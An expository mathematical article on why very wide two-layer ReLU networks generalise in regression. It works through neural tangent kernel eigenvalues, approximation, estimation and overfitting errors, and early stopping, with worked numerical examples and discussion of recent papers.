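# Approximation, estimation and overfitting errors in bounds for overparameterised networks, and why the data required grows as kernel eigenvalues shrink

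## Regression with very wide networks, and the kernel that describes their training

A generalisation bound is a mathematical guarantee about how well a predictor fitted to a limited set of examples will do on new ones. Such guarantees are hard to obtain for neural networks, because a modern network usually has far more adjustable weights than training examples and can fit those examples exactly even where their labels are wrong. One line of theory studies extremely wide networks, whose training is simple enough to solve by hand. The error of the trained network is then at most the sum of an approximation error, which would remain even with unlimited data, and an estimation error, which comes from having only finitely many examples. The overfitting error is defined separately, as the increase in error if training continues until the network has fitted the noise in the labels. The size of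 each depends on the eigenvalues of a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. When the relevant eigenvalues are small, the bounds require a lot of data.

The setting throughout is regression. Each example is a pair (x, y), where the input x is a list of d numbers and the label y is a single number. A predictor f assigns a number f(x) to every input, and its risk is the expected squared error on a fresh example, R(f) = E[(f(x) − y)²]. The predictor with the smallest possible risk is the average label given the input, f*(x) = E[y | x], which goes by the name of target function. The difference y − f*(x) is the label noise, and it averages to zero at every input. To see what an imperfect predictor loses, write f(x) − y as (f(x) − f*(x)) − (y − f*(x)), square it and take the expectation. The cross term vanishes because the noise averages to zero, which leaves

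R(f) = E[(f(x) − f*(x))²] + E[(y − f*(x))²].

The first term is the excess risk, R(f) − R(f*), which is the squared distance ‖f − f*‖² between the predictor and the target, averaged over inputs. No predictor can reduce the second term.

We cannot compute the risk directly because the distribution of the data is unknown, but we can compute the training error, which is the average of (f(x_i) − y_i)² over the n training examples. A predictor with zero training error interpolates the data. If the labels are noisy, it also fits the noise. Suppose each label equals the target plus or minus 0.1, with the sign decided by a coin toss. The target then has a training error of 0.01, and an interpolating predictor misses the target by 0.1 at every training input. Overparameterised networks, which have more trainable weights than training examples, can often interpolate noisy labels easily, and it is puzzling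 that many of them still predict well.

### Bounds that cover every network at once

The classical way to control the gap between training error and risk is a uniform convergence bound. It limits the largest gap over all predictors in a class, so it holds whichever one training picks, but it gets weaker as the class gets richer. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested how rich the class of ordinary networks is by replacing every label in CIFAR10, a standard set of small images in ten categories, with a random one. An Inception network with 1,649,402 parameters still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, and 9.78% on the test images, which is chance level. With the true labels and no explicit regularisation, the same architecture reached 100% on the training images and 85.75% on the test images. A bound that depends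 only on the class of networks must cover both runs, and so must allow for a gap of about 90 percentage points. Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of richness, is the average success of a class at matching random ±1 labels, and it is near its maximum of 1 for a class that can match any labels. Zhang and colleagues also constructed a two-layer network with only 2n + d parameters that fits any labelling of n inputs in d dimensions. Theorists call the resulting bounds vacuous, which *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) defines as meaning that the guaranteed limit on the error is larger than the largest value the loss can take.

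*Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) argues that uniform bounds can fail even when the class is restricted to the networks that gradient descent finds. Nagarajan and Kolter trained five-layer networks on images of handwritten digits, one example at a time. The test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), while two published bounds based on the size of the weights grew at least as fast as n^0.68, though the bounds behaved better with larger batches. They then constructed three settings, among them a linear classifier and a wide ReLU network, in which gradient descent provably generalises well. In each, they kept only the classifiers that gradient descent outputs, all with test error at most ε, and showed that a two-sided uniform bound over this class is still at least 1 − ε or nearly so. This requires that, for a typical training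 sample, some classifier in the class that was learned from other data misclassifies nearly every point in the sample, despite its low test error. The examples are artificial and concern classification, and Nagarajan and Kolter allow that uniform convergence may still work under explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

By 2026 only the first half of this debate looks settled. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, start from the premise that bounds over the whole parameter space are vacuous. They also credit Nagarajan and Kolter with proving that, for deep networks, no class chosen before seeing the data can give an informative uniform bound, but three constructed examples cannsupport so general a claim. The newer bounds they survey cover only the weights that training visits on the sample at hand. Nagarajan and Kolter's construction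 does not directly rule these out, because their class pools the outputs from many possible samples. The newer bounds need an extra term for how strongly the visited set depends on the data. That term is intractable for practical optimisers, so the most recent work replaces it with an assumption of stability, meaning that changing a few examples changes the outcome only a little. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) objects that classical stability arguments need global Lipschitz constants (fixed limits on how fast the loss can change), which are unavailable for nonconvex losses. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) returns to the random labels and concludes that networks lack a simple model class even in an effective sense, yet generalise on natural data. If so, the simplicity of the class cannot explain why they generalise.

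### A two-layer network and its gradient flow

Kernel theory offers one such explanation, at least for very wide networks, because it describes the single path that training takes and so doesn't need a bound over all networks. Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2024) used this approach in *Benign Overfitting for Regression with Trained Two-Layer ReLU Networks*. They proved that for any bounded target function, a network trained for the right length of time has both small training error and small excess risk, provided that the sample size, width and input dimension satisfy a list of conditions. Most of the difficulty lies in these conditions, which involve the eigenvalues of the kernel.

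Their network has m hidden neurons and computes

f_W(x) = (1/√m) · Σ_j a_j · max{0, w_j·x}, with j running from 1 to m.

Each neuron j has a vector w_j of d weights and applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU) to the inner product w_j·x, outputting the product if it is positive and zero otherwise. No constant (bias) is added to w_j·x, so the boundary between inputs that activate a neuron and those that do not always passes through the origin. The output weights a_j are set to +1 or −1 at random and stay fixed, so training changes only the matrix W of hidden weights, which has md entries. Fixing the output weights limits the network less than it might seem to, because there are only m of them.

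The inputs follow the uniform distribution on the unit sphere in d dimensions, and the labels lie between −1 and 1. At initialisation, half the neurons have vectors w_j with independent standard Gaussian entries. The other half copy these vectors but have opposite output signs, so the two halves cancel and the untrained network outputs zero everywhere. The initial error is therefore the target function itself, which simplifies the later formulas.

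Training follows gradient flow, the idealisation of gradient descent in which the step size shrinks to zero and the weights move continuously in the direction that reduces the error fastest:

dW/dt = −∇_W R(f_W).

The time t is roughly the number of steps multiplied by the step size. As written, the flow uses the true risk R, as if the network could train on unlimited data. This version is impossible to run in practice but easier to analyse, and Park and colleagues compare the flow on n real examples against it.

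### Why a wide network behaves like a linear model

The gradient of the output with respect to one neuron's weights is

(1/√m) · a_j · 1{w_j·x > 0} · x,

where the indicator 1{·} equals 1 if the neuron is active on x and 0 if it is not. Its length is at most 1/√m. Suppose now that every neuron moves a distance of about 1/√m, in whichever direction helps. Each contributes a change of about (1/√m)·(1/√m) = 1/m to the output, and m such contributions add up to a change of order one. The network can thus alter its predictions substantially while each weight vector, whose initial length is about √d, hardly moves. The wider the network, the smaller the movement.

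The set of active neurons hardly changes either. A neuron can switch on or off at a given input x only if w_j·x began within about 1/√m of zero, and for a standard Gaussian number the probability of that is itself of order 1/√m. One may therefore treat the indicators as frozen at their initial values and replace the network by its first-order expansion around the initial weights:

f_W(x) ≈ (1/√m) · Σ_j a_j · 1{w_j(0)·x > 0} · (w_j − w_j(0))·x.

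This expression is linear in the weight changes but nonlinear in the input, so training it under squared loss is ordinary linear regression on a large set of random features. Montanari and Zhong (2022), in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, analysed the same linearised model with a general activation function and slightly different scaling. They proved that, with high probability, it can interpolate arbitrary labels once the number of parameters md exceeds n by a logarithmic factor. Beyond that point, its test error is close to that of regression with the infinite-width kernel. The width required for the original nonlinear network is harder to determine and depends on the eigenvalues.

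The conditions under which the linear approximation holds are called the kernel regime, or lazy training. The main criticism of this regime is that the network does not learn new features from the data. If the neurons barely move, the features they compute are the random ones they started with. Park and colleagues say they share this concern, but defend the regime because regression outside it is still extremely hard to analyse. Zhao (2026) similarly argues in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a lazy-training theorem may explain why a very wide network converges but leave feature learning unexplained. Results in this regime are best read as results about one tractable kind of training.

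### The neural tangent kernel

The next step is to leave the weights behind and track the predictions. By the chain rule, the prediction at an input x changes at the rate ⟨∇_W f_t(x), dW/dt⟩, where f_t is the network at time t and the angle brackets denote the inner product. The gradient of the risk is

∇_W R = −2 · E_x'[(f*(x') − f_t(x')) · ∇_W f_t(x')],

where the label has given way to f*(x') because the noise averages out. Substituting this into the gradient flow gives

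df_t(x)/dt = 2 · E_x'[κ_t(x, x') · (f*(x') − f_t(x'))], with κ_t(x, x') = ⟨∇_W f_t(x), ∇_W f_t(x')⟩.

The function κ_t is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. An error at x' changes the prediction at x in proportion to κ_t(x, x'), so the kernel measures how much a correction at one input carries over to another. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks in the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Bowman, 2023) traces the idea to Jacot and colleagues (2018), who showed that the kernel stays constant throughout training in the limit of infinite width.

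For the two-layer network one can compute this constant kernel by elementary geometry. Multiplying the gradients at x and x' and summing over neurons gives

κ_W(x, x') = (x·x') · (fraction of neurons active on both x and x').

As the width grows, the fraction approaches the probability that a random Gaussian vector w has a positive inner product with both inputs. Only the component of w in the plane through x and x' matters, and its direction is uniform on the circle. Let θ be the angle between the inputs. The directions that activate the neuron on x fill a half-circle, those for x' fill another half-circle turned by θ, and the two overlap in an arc of length π − θ. The probability is (π − θ)/(2π). Writing z = x·x' and θ = arccos(z), the kernel is

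κ(z) = z · (1/2 − arccos(z)/(2π)).

The kernel equals 1/2 for identical inputs, 1/6 for inputs 60 degrees apart, zero at 90 degrees and −1/12 at 120 degrees. It is also zero for opposite inputs, since no neuron is active on both x and −x.

### Eigenfunctions and exponential decay

With the kernel fixed, the training equation becomes linear, and the standard tool for a linear equation is to find the directions in which it decouples. Define the kernel operator H, which turns a function g into a weighted average of its values:

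(Hg)(x) = E_x'[κ(x·x') · g(x')].

An eigenfunction of H is a pattern over inputs that the operator only rescales, Hφ_l = λ_l φ_l, and the factor λ_l is its eigenvalue. The eigenvalues are never negative, and in decreasing order λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ … they tend to zero. The eigenfunctions have unit length, are orthogonal to one another, and together can represent any function with finite average square, the target included. (On the sphere they are the spherical harmonics, the counterparts of sines and cosines.)

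Let r_t = f* − f_t be the part of the target still to be learned at time t. The training equation then reads

dr_t/dt = −2 H r_t.

Now take the component of r_t along eigenfunction l, c_l(t) = E[r_t(x) · φ_l(x)]. Because H merely multiplies φ_l by λ_l, the equation for this component involves no other: dc_l/dt = −2λ_l c_l. Its solution is

c_l(t) = exp(−2λ_l t) · c_l(0),

and since the network starts at zero, c_l(0) is the component of the target itself. The excess risk is the sum of the squared components, Σ_l exp(−4λ_l t) · c_l(0)². Bowman's version has λ in place of 2λ, because the loss there carries a factor of one half; the difference is bookkeeping.

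Each pattern in the target is therefore learned at its own rate. The error along eigenfunction l halves every ln 2/(2λ_l), or about 0.35/λ_l, units of time, so a pattern with an eigenvalue a hundred times smaller takes a hundred times as long. If the eigenvalue is zero, the error never shrinks. Because the eigenvalues tend to zero, no single rate holds for every target, and however long training lasts, there is some target on which it has made almost no progress.

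Training on n real examples obeys a similar equation. Let e_t be the vector of the n differences y_i − f̂_t(x_i) between the labels and the predictions of the network trained on the sample. The same chain-rule argument, with an average over examples in place of the expectation, gives de_t/dt = −(2/n) K e_t, where K is the n × n matrix with entries κ(x_i·x_j). This matrix has only n eigenvalues. Bowman notes that the smallest is positive under weak conditions, for instance that no two inputs are parallel. The training error then falls to zero at least as fast as exp(−4λ_min(K) t/n). But e_t includes the label noise, which the flow on unlimited data averaged away at the first step. The finite-sample flow therefore fits the noise along each eigenvector of K at the same rate as it fits the target along that eigenvector.

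## Three error terms and what each one measures

A network trained on n noisy examples can miss the target because training stopped too soon, the sample was small, or training continued until the network fitted the noise. To separate these causes, theorists choose an intermediate predictor and measure its distance from the trained network and from the target. The traditional choice is the best member of a fixed class of functions, but this works poorly for overparameterised networks. A better choice is the predictor that the same training would produce on unlimited data.

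### The split for a fixed class of functions

Let F be a class of predictors, for example all networks of a given size. Write f_F for the member with the smallest risk and f̂_F for the member with the smallest training error. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, start from the standard identity

R(f̂_F) − R(f*) = [R(f_F) − R(f*)] + [R(f̂_F) − R(f_F)],

averaged over training sets. The approximation error, R(f_F) − R(f*), is what even the best member of the class gets wrong. The estimation error, R(f̂_F) − R(f_F), is the price of choosing by training error instead of by risk. A larger class lowers the approximation error and raises the estimation error, while more data lowers only the estimation error.

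Petersen and Zech (2025) give a short argument that bounds the estimation error in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*. Let G be the largest gap between risk and training error over the class. The risk of f̂_F exceeds its training error by at most G. Its training error is no larger than that of f_F, because f̂_F minimises the training error. The training error of f_F, in turn, exceeds its risk by at most G. Together, these give R(f̂_F) ≤ R(f_F) + 2G, so the estimation error is at most 2G. For networks of fixed depth with p bounded weights, Petersen and Zech show that G is at most of order √(p·log(pn)/n). The approximation error falls like p^(−r), where r is roughly the smoothness of the target divided by the input dimension, so the best network size balances the approximation error against the estimation error.

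Bottou and Bousquet added a term for computation. Finding f̂_F exactly can take a lot of computation, so the algorithm may stop at some f̃ whose training error is within a tolerance ρ of the minimum. This adds an optimisation error, R(f̃) − R(f̂_F), to the excess risk. If data are scarce and computing time is plentiful, one can make ρ small enough to ignore this term. If computing time is the limit, a less precise optimiser may give better results because it can process more examples. For convex problems with a fixed number of parameters, they found that stochastic gradient descent, which uses one example per step, needs time proportional to 1/ε to bring the excess risk within ε of its lowest achievable value. Ordinary gradient descent needs time between 1/ε and 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, depending on how fast the estimation error shrinks with n. Yet stochastic gradient descent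 is much slower at minimising the training error.

### When the class can fit any labels

The split assumes that the training error has one minimiser, as Bottou and Bousquet say, but a class that can fit any labels has many. Suppose the labels are again equal to the target plus or minus 0.1. One predictor follows the target everywhere except for extremely narrow spikes that reach the noisy label at each training input. Another has similar spikes but is zero everywhere else. Both have zero training error, so either could be f̂_F. The first has excess risk close to zero, while the second has excess risk close to ‖f*‖², the same as a predictor that has learned nothing. The approximation error of the class is near zero in both cases, so the split assigns the whole excess risk to estimation without narrowing down its size.

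The bound 2G does not help either, since √(p·log(pn)/n) is larger than 1 once p exceeds n. Petersen and Zech plot well-known image classifiers from a contest with 1.2 million training images. All of them have more parameters than images, the largest by a factor of about 1,000. Petersen and Zech point out that a vacuous upper bound does not prove that learning fails.

One repair is to measure the class by the size of its weights instead of their number. *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (Huang, Rosasco and colleagues, 2026) limits the product of the norms of the layers' weight matrices to at most K. The estimation error is then at most of order K/√n, however wide the network, and the approximation error falls like K^(−γ) for some γ that depends on the target. Setting the two equal gives K = n^(1/(2(γ+1))), so there is still a trade-off, now controlled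 by K instead of the number of parameters. *Learning with Norm Constrained, Over-parameterized, Two-layer Neural Networks* (Liu, Dadi and Cevher, 2024) also obtains bounds that do not depend on the width, using a norm suited to two-layer networks.

These results show that a fixed class can still be useful, but they have limitations. For a general target with four inputs and bounded slope, the guaranteed error of Huang and colleagues shrinks like n^(−1/17), whereas the best possible rate for such targets is n^(−1/3). Halving the guaranteed error takes 2^17, or about 131,000, times as much data under their bound and 8 times as much at the best rate. They do not know whether their analysis is sharp. For the norm that Liu and colleagues use, the optimisation problem is normally NP-hard, so the guarantee may concern a predictor that nobody can compute efficiently. Ordinary training also imposes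 no limit K. Gradient descent may tend towards small weights by itself, and in linear regression it provably converges to the solution with the smallest norm. But Park and colleagues note that little is known about which solutions it leads to in two-layer ReLU networks, so they do not use a fixed class.

### Splitting the error along the training path

Their model is kernel ridge regression, which chooses a function f̂_λ to minimise

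R̂(f) + λ‖f‖²_H,

where R̂ is the training error and λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. (The λ without a subscript is the regularisation level, and λ_l is still an eigenvalue.) For a function with components c_l along the eigenfunctions of the kernel, ‖f‖²_H is the sum of c_l²/λ_l, so patterns with small eigenvalues are expensive to use. Let f_λ be the minimiser when the true risk replaces the training error. It is a single definite function, and the triangle inequality gives

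‖f̂_λ − f*‖ ≤ ‖f̂_λ − f_λ‖ + ‖f_λ − f*‖.

The term ‖f_λ − f*‖ depends on the penalty and the target but not on the sample. The term ‖f̂_λ − f_λ‖ measures the difference between the functions that the same procedure produces from two amounts of data, and we can bound it without considering every function the procedure could have chosen.

Stopping training sooner has much the same effect as a heavier ridge penalty. With unlimited data, ridge regression treats each pattern separately. It minimises (c − c_l)² + λc²/λ_l, where c_l is the target's component, and the solution is c = c_l·λ_l/(λ_l + λ). Gradient flow run for time t instead recovers c_l·(1 − exp(−2λ_l t)), by the formula from the previous section. When λ = 1/(2t), ridge regression recovers 9.1% of the component and gradient flow 9.5% for a pattern with λ_l = λ/10. At λ_l = λ the figures are 50% and 63%, and at λ_l = 10λ they are 91%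 and 99.995%. Both procedures keep the patterns with large eigenvalues and suppress the rest.

Park and colleagues accordingly write

‖f̂_t − f*‖ ≤ ‖f̂_t − f_t‖ + ‖f_t − f*‖,

where f̂_t is the network after time t of gradient flow on the n examples and f_t is a network of the same architecture, with the same initial weights, after the same time on unlimited data. From here on, estimation error means ‖f̂_t − f_t‖ and approximation error means ‖f_t − f*‖. Most earlier analyses compared the trained network with a linearised model or with kernel regression. Using the same finite network for both paths leaves only the data to cause a difference between them.

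At time zero both networks output zero, so the estimation error is zero and the approximation error is ‖f*‖. As training proceeds, the approximation error falls for every part of the target that has a positive eigenvalue, while the estimation error tends to grow, because f̂_t depends on the noise and the particular sample and f_t does not. The choice of t therefore trades approximation error against estimation error, as the choice of class did in the older split. The error from stopping too soon, which was part of the optimisation error in that split, now counts as approximation error.

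The two terms are distances, whereas the excess risk is a squared distance. Park and colleagues bring each term below ε/2, so the distance is at most ε and the excess risk is at most ε². Their generalisation theorem bounds the excess risk only by ε, which is weaker when ε is below 1. The n required to achieve this depends on the eigenvalues.

### Overfitting error and training error

Stopping at a good time keeps both terms small, but practitioners often train until the network fits every label. The overfitting error is the further loss this causes:

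overfitting error = (excess risk of f̂_t as t → ∞) − (smallest excess risk of f̂_t over all t),

on the assumption that the training error does tend to zero. It can never be negative. It is also the optimisation error of Bottou and Bousquet with the sign reversed, if one takes their exact minimiser to be the interpolating network and their approximate solution to be the network stopped at the best time. In their account an inexact minimiser normally costs something, whereas with noisy labels it can be an advantage.

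The overfitting error is easy to confuse with the training error, partly because "overfitting" has several uses. Park and colleagues give the title "Overfitting" to a theorem that bounds the training error by exp(−t/(4d)). This bound applies only to the n training examples and implies nothing about new data. The two predictors with narrow spikes, for instance, have the same training error but very different excess risks.

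A small training error shows that the network has fitted some of the noise only if it is below the target's own training error, which is 0.01 in the same example. A guarantee that the training error is below 0.05 is therefore not enough, because a predictor that ignores the noise can also meet it.

Park and colleagues' theorem on benign overfitting bounds both the training error and the excess risk at a single chosen time. When ε is below the noise level, the theorem shows that a network can fit some of the noise and still predict well. But it does not bound the overfitting error as defined here, because its bound on the excess risk does not extend to the end of training. Whether the remaining training harms prediction depends on the kernel and the dimension.

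| Quantity | What it compares | Effect of longer training |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | f_t with the target | Falls |
| Estimation error | f̂_t with f_t | Usually grows |
| Overfitting error | The interpolating network with the best-stopped one | None, since it covers the whole path |
| Training error | f̂_t with the labels in the sample | Falls |

### How the terms relate to bias and variance

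Statisticians more often divide the error into bias and variance, and Huang and colleagues describe approximation and estimation error in those terms. For the path split, the match is close but not exact. Let f̄_t be the average of f̂_t over all training samples of size n. The average excess risk then equals

‖f̄_t − f*‖² + E‖f̂_t − f̄_t‖²,

the squared bias plus the variance. This is an equality, whereas the path split gives only an upper bound. The more important difference is that bias uses the average predictor f̄_t where the approximation error uses f_t, and the two are generally different functions.

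A kernel with a single pattern φ and eigenvalue λ_1 shows why. Suppose the target is a multiple of φ and the labels have no noise. On unlimited data, the flow leaves a fraction exp(−2λ_1 t) of the target unlearned. On a sample, it leaves exp(−2sλ_1 t), where s is the average of φ(x_i)² over the training inputs. That average equals 1 in expectation but varies from sample to sample. If s is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability and 2λ_1 t = 2, the unlearned fraction is exp(−1) = 0.37 or exp(−3) = 0.05. The average is 0.21, compared with exp(−2) = 0.14 on unlimited data. On average, then, the network trained on a sample has learned less of the target by time t than the one trained on unlimited data. The path split counts this gap, which is part of the bias, as estimation error.

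The overfitting error is the difference between the total error at two points in training, so it corresponds to neither bias nor variance. It is large when further training adds more variance than the bias it removes.

### A worked example with independent patterns

The trade-off is easiest to see in a model that treats each eigenfunction separately. To estimate the target's component c_l from data, average y_i·φ_l(x_i) over the n examples. If the noise has variance σ² and is independent of the inputs, it adds an error of variance σ²/n to this average. The idealised model supposes that this is the only error and that it is independent across patterns. Now keep the first L estimates and set all the others to zero. The expected excess risk is

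(sum of c_l² over l > L) + L·σ²/n.

The sum is the target's spectral tail, and it serves as the squared approximation error. Each pattern kept adds σ²/n to the squared estimation error, even if the target contains little of that pattern.

In one example, the eigenvalues are λ_l = l^(−2), the squared target components are c_l² = l^(−2), the noise variance is 1 and n = 10,000. The tail, which is the sum of c_l² over l > L, lies between 1/(L+1) and 1/L, so the total error is about 1/L + L/n.

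| Patterns kept, L | Approximation part, 1/L | Estimation part, L/n | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.101 |

Setting the derivative −1/L² + 1/n to zero gives L = √n = 100, so the middle row is the optimum, with a total error of 2/√n = 0.02. Halving that error takes four times as much data. Keeping ten times too few patterns gives the same total error as keeping ten times too many, but approximation error dominates in the first case and estimation error in the second. Keeping as many patterns as there are examples, L = 10,000, is a crude stand-in for interpolation. The total then rises to about 1, which would make the overfitting error about 0.98.

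The eigenvalues have not entered the cost so far. They determine how long it takes to reach a given L. Gradient flow learns pattern l in a time of about 1/(2λ_l) = l²/2, so it reaches the tenth pattern at about t = 50, the hundredth at 5,000 and the thousandth at 500,000. It doesn't cut off sharply at L, however. At time t it has recovered a fraction 1 − exp(−2t/l²) of each estimate, so the expected excess risk is

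Σ_l l^(−2)·exp(−4t/l²) + (1/n)·Σ_l (1 − exp(−2t/l²))².

When t is large, integrals over l from zero to infinity approximate both sums well. Substituting u = 1/l turns the approximation part into the integral of exp(−4tu²), which is √π/(4√t), or 0.443/√t. In the estimation part, with a = 2t, the square expands to 2(1 − exp(−a/l²)) − (1 − exp(−2a/l²)). Since the integral of 1 − exp(−a/l²) is √(πa), the estimation part is (2 − √2)·√(2πt)/n, or 1.468·√t/n. The total is smallest when the two parts are equal, at t = 0.302n, or about 3,000, where it is 0.016. Stopping gradient flow at the right moment does slightly better here than a sharp cut-off.

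The model treats the patterns as exactly orthogonal, but on a finite sample they are not, so the estimate of one component includes small contributions from all the others. The squared components in the example sum to π²/6, or about 1.64. If the patterns have roughly constant magnitude and each component is estimated by a plain average, these contributions add a variance of about 1.6/n to each estimate, which is more than the noise adds. Fitting the L patterns jointly by least squares removes most of this error while L is well below n, but the joint fit becomes unstable as L approaches n, so the figure of 0.98 is only a rough illustration. The model also assumes a fixed kernel, so it leaves out the effect of the network's width. The example is not an instance of the theorem of Park and colleagues, because that theorem requires labels between −1 and 1, which rules out noise of variance 1 on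 top of a nonzero target.

### The best time to stop

Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026), in *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*, derived the best stopping time for a family of such spectra. Their eigenvalues fall as l^(−(1+α)) for some α > 0, and they draw the target's weights at random so that its squared components fall at the same rate on average. The worked example is the case α = 1, but their noise is of a different kind. Their labels are exact, and fresh random noise with a variance of 2/β per unit of time disturbs the weights at every moment of training, so a large β means little noise.

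Their general theory tracks how the patterns affect one another through the shared sample. To get the stopping time they ignore those effects and let each pattern evolve independently. The squared bias then falls with time as (nt)^(−α/(1+α)). The variance is proportional to the number of patterns learned so far, and each contributes as much as it would in the coordinate model with σ² = 1/β. Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives

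t* = (β/2)·α/(1+α),

and the error at that time shrinks as (nβ)^(−α/(1+α)) if the number of features is unlimited. More noise calls for an earlier stop, and a faster-falling spectrum for a later one, though never later than β/2. Putting α = 1, β = 1 and n = 10,000 into their formula gives an excess risk of 0.025, after doubling their loss, which carries a factor of one half. That is close to the 0.02 and 0.016 found above, and the error again shrinks as 1/√n.

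Kramp and colleagues emphasise that t* does not depend on the number of examples. This is partly because they train on the sum of the squared errors, so each additional example speeds up learning, whereas the flow used so far follows the average. In that flow's units of time, their stopping time is n·t*/2, which for a fixed β grows in proportion to n, like the 0.302n in the worked example. With more data, the network has learned more patterns by the time it should stop.

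In simulations with 100 examples, 100 features and α = 1/2, averaged over 5,000 random data sets, the best stopping time followed the predicted line in β. The predicted error is less reliable because finite-size corrections are large at these sizes. The formula also underestimates the bias, since variation between samples slows learning, as in the single-pattern example. Kramp and colleagues also varied an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights. A stronger penalty limited the late rise in error but barely changed the lowest error along the path or when it occurred. The overfitting error can therefore change a lot while the best achievable error stays almost the same.

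## Which parts of a target are learned, and how long each takes

In the worked example above, the eigenvalues and the squared components of the target both fell as l^(−2) to keep the arithmetic simple, but the two decays are distinct. The eigenvalue λ_l depends on the kernel and the input distribution, and it determines how fast the network learns pattern l. The squared component c_l² depends on the target and determines how much error remains until the network learns that pattern. A linear target is equally easy whether the later eigenvalues fall quickly or slowly, because it contains none of the later patterns. Calculating the training time requires both sequences, because the components determine the last pattern the network must learn and the eigenvalue for that pattern determines how long learning it takes.

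### The eigenvalue that training must reach

Park and colleagues turn this into a definition. For a desired accuracy ε, let L_ε be an index beyond which little of the target remains:

(sum of c_l² over l > L_ε)^(1/2) ≤ ε/4.

Any such index will do, but the smallest one gives the best bound. The eigenvalue at that index is λ_ε, and the training time is

T_ε = (2/λ_ε)·log(2/ε),

with the natural logarithm. The tail here is a distance, so its square must be below ε²/16.

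Their approximation theorem concerns the network f_t trained on unlimited data. If the network is wide enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ its distance from the target satisfies

‖f_t − f*‖ ≤ exp(−λ_ε t/2)

for as long as the first L_ε patterns hold at least half of the squared error. At t = T_ε the right-hand side equals ε/2, which is the share of the total error that Park and colleagues allow for approximation.

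The proof follows the remaining error r_t = f* − f_t. Write ⟨g, h⟩ for the average of g(x)·h(x) over inputs, and H_t for the kernel operator of the actual network at time t. Gradient flow then gives

d‖r_t‖²/dt = −4⟨r_t, H_t r_t⟩.

If H_t were equal to the infinite-width operator H, the right-hand side would be −4·Σ λ_l c_l(t)², where c_l(t) is the component of r_t along pattern l. Because the eigenvalues tend to zero, this sum can be tiny even when the error is large. To bound the sum from below, it is enough to keep the first L_ε terms, whose eigenvalues are all at least λ_ε. As long as these terms account for at least half of the squared error, the sum is at least λ_ε‖r_t‖²/2, so the squared error falls at a rate of at least 2λ_ε‖r_t‖².

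The actual operator differs from H because the network has finitely many random neurons and because the neurons move. The random draw contributes a difference of at most 5√(log(2m)/m). Each neuron moves at a speed of at most √(2/(md))·‖r_t‖. If the error decays as claimed, integrating this speed gives a total distance below 2√2/(λ_ε√(md)), however long training lasts. This distance bound relies on the error decaying, which in turn relies on the neurons staying close to their starting points. Park and colleagues therefore prove both statements together by induction over continuous time, showing that if both hold up to some moment, they also hold a little longer. In a wide network, the two differences reduce the decay rate by at most half, so d‖r_t‖²/dt ≤ −λ_ε‖r_t‖². Since the target has length at most 1, the exponential bound follows.

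At infinite width, the error in the first L_ε patterns falls at least as fast as exp(−2λ_ε t), so the theorem's rate is a quarter of the true one. This factor of four matters little compared with the factor 1/λ_ε.

One step of the proof needs a repair, however. Split r_t into its leading part p_t, on the first L_ε patterns, and the remainder q_t, which starts at or below ε/4. Park and colleagues argue that q_t never grows. Their calculation moves the weights along the gradient of the remainder alone, whereas in training the weights follow the gradient of the whole error. The correct derivative is

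d‖q_t‖²/dt = −4⟨q_t, H_t q_t⟩ − 4⟨q_t, H_t p_t⟩,

and their version lacks the last term. That term would vanish for H, which does not mix patterns, but it need not vanish for H_t. If H_t stays within a distance γ of H, the term is at most 4γ‖q_t‖‖p_t‖. The length of q_t then grows at a rate of at most 2γ‖p_t‖ ≤ 2γ·exp(−λ_ε t/2), which adds up to at most 4γ/λ_ε over the whole of training.

If the remainder becomes as large as the leading part at some time before T_ε, the exponential bound stops applying. At that time, ‖r_t‖ = √2·‖q_t‖ ≤ √2·(ε/4 + 4γ/λ_ε), which is below ε/2 if γ is at most ελ_ε/39. Gradient flow on the true risk never increases the error, so the error is still below ε/2 at T_ε. The conclusion still holds, but the kernel must stay closer to its limit than the published conditions require, by a factor of order ε, which requires a wider network.

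### Why the smallest eigenvalue is the wrong quantity

Analyses of training error alone can avoid choosing an L_ε by relying on the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix, which is usually positive. An influential line of work used this eigenvalue to guarantee that gradient descent fits the training examples exponentially fast, whatever the labels.

In *On Learning Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, Su and Yang (2019) showed that this guarantee weakens as the data set grows. With probability at least 1 − δ, each eigenvalue of the matrix with entries κ(x_i·x_j)/n lies within about √(8·log(4/δ)/n) of the corresponding eigenvalue of the operator, apart from a difference that vanishes as the network widens. The operator's eigenvalues tend to zero, so the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix must also tend to zero as n grows. A bound that depends on this smallest eigenvalue therefore gives ever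 slower training rates on larger data sets, even when the target is a simple linear function.

Su and Yang replaced the smallest eigenvalue with one that the target determines. Keep the leading eigenspaces down to an eigenvalue λ. With step size 1, the square root of the training error after t steps is then at most the sum of

- (1 − 3λ/4)^t,
- a term of order 1/√n, divided by the gap between λ and the next distinct eigenvalue,
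- 2√2 times the largest value, over all inputs, of the part of the target outside those eigenspaces.

The rate no longer depends on n. This is the same idea as λ_ε and came five years earlier, but the problem is narrower because the labels have no noise and the theorem covers the training error, not the risk. With unlimited data, the setting Park and colleagues study, the eigenvalues have no positive minimum, so some cut-off is unavoidable.

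Su and Yang also trained networks of 2,000 neurons on 1,000 examples of random linear and quadratic functions. Training slowed as the dimension rose, and quadratic functions took longer than linear ones. They cite two older observations that fit the same account, namely that in a standard set of handwritten digits, the data lie mostly in the first few eigenspaces and corrupting some of the labels slows training.

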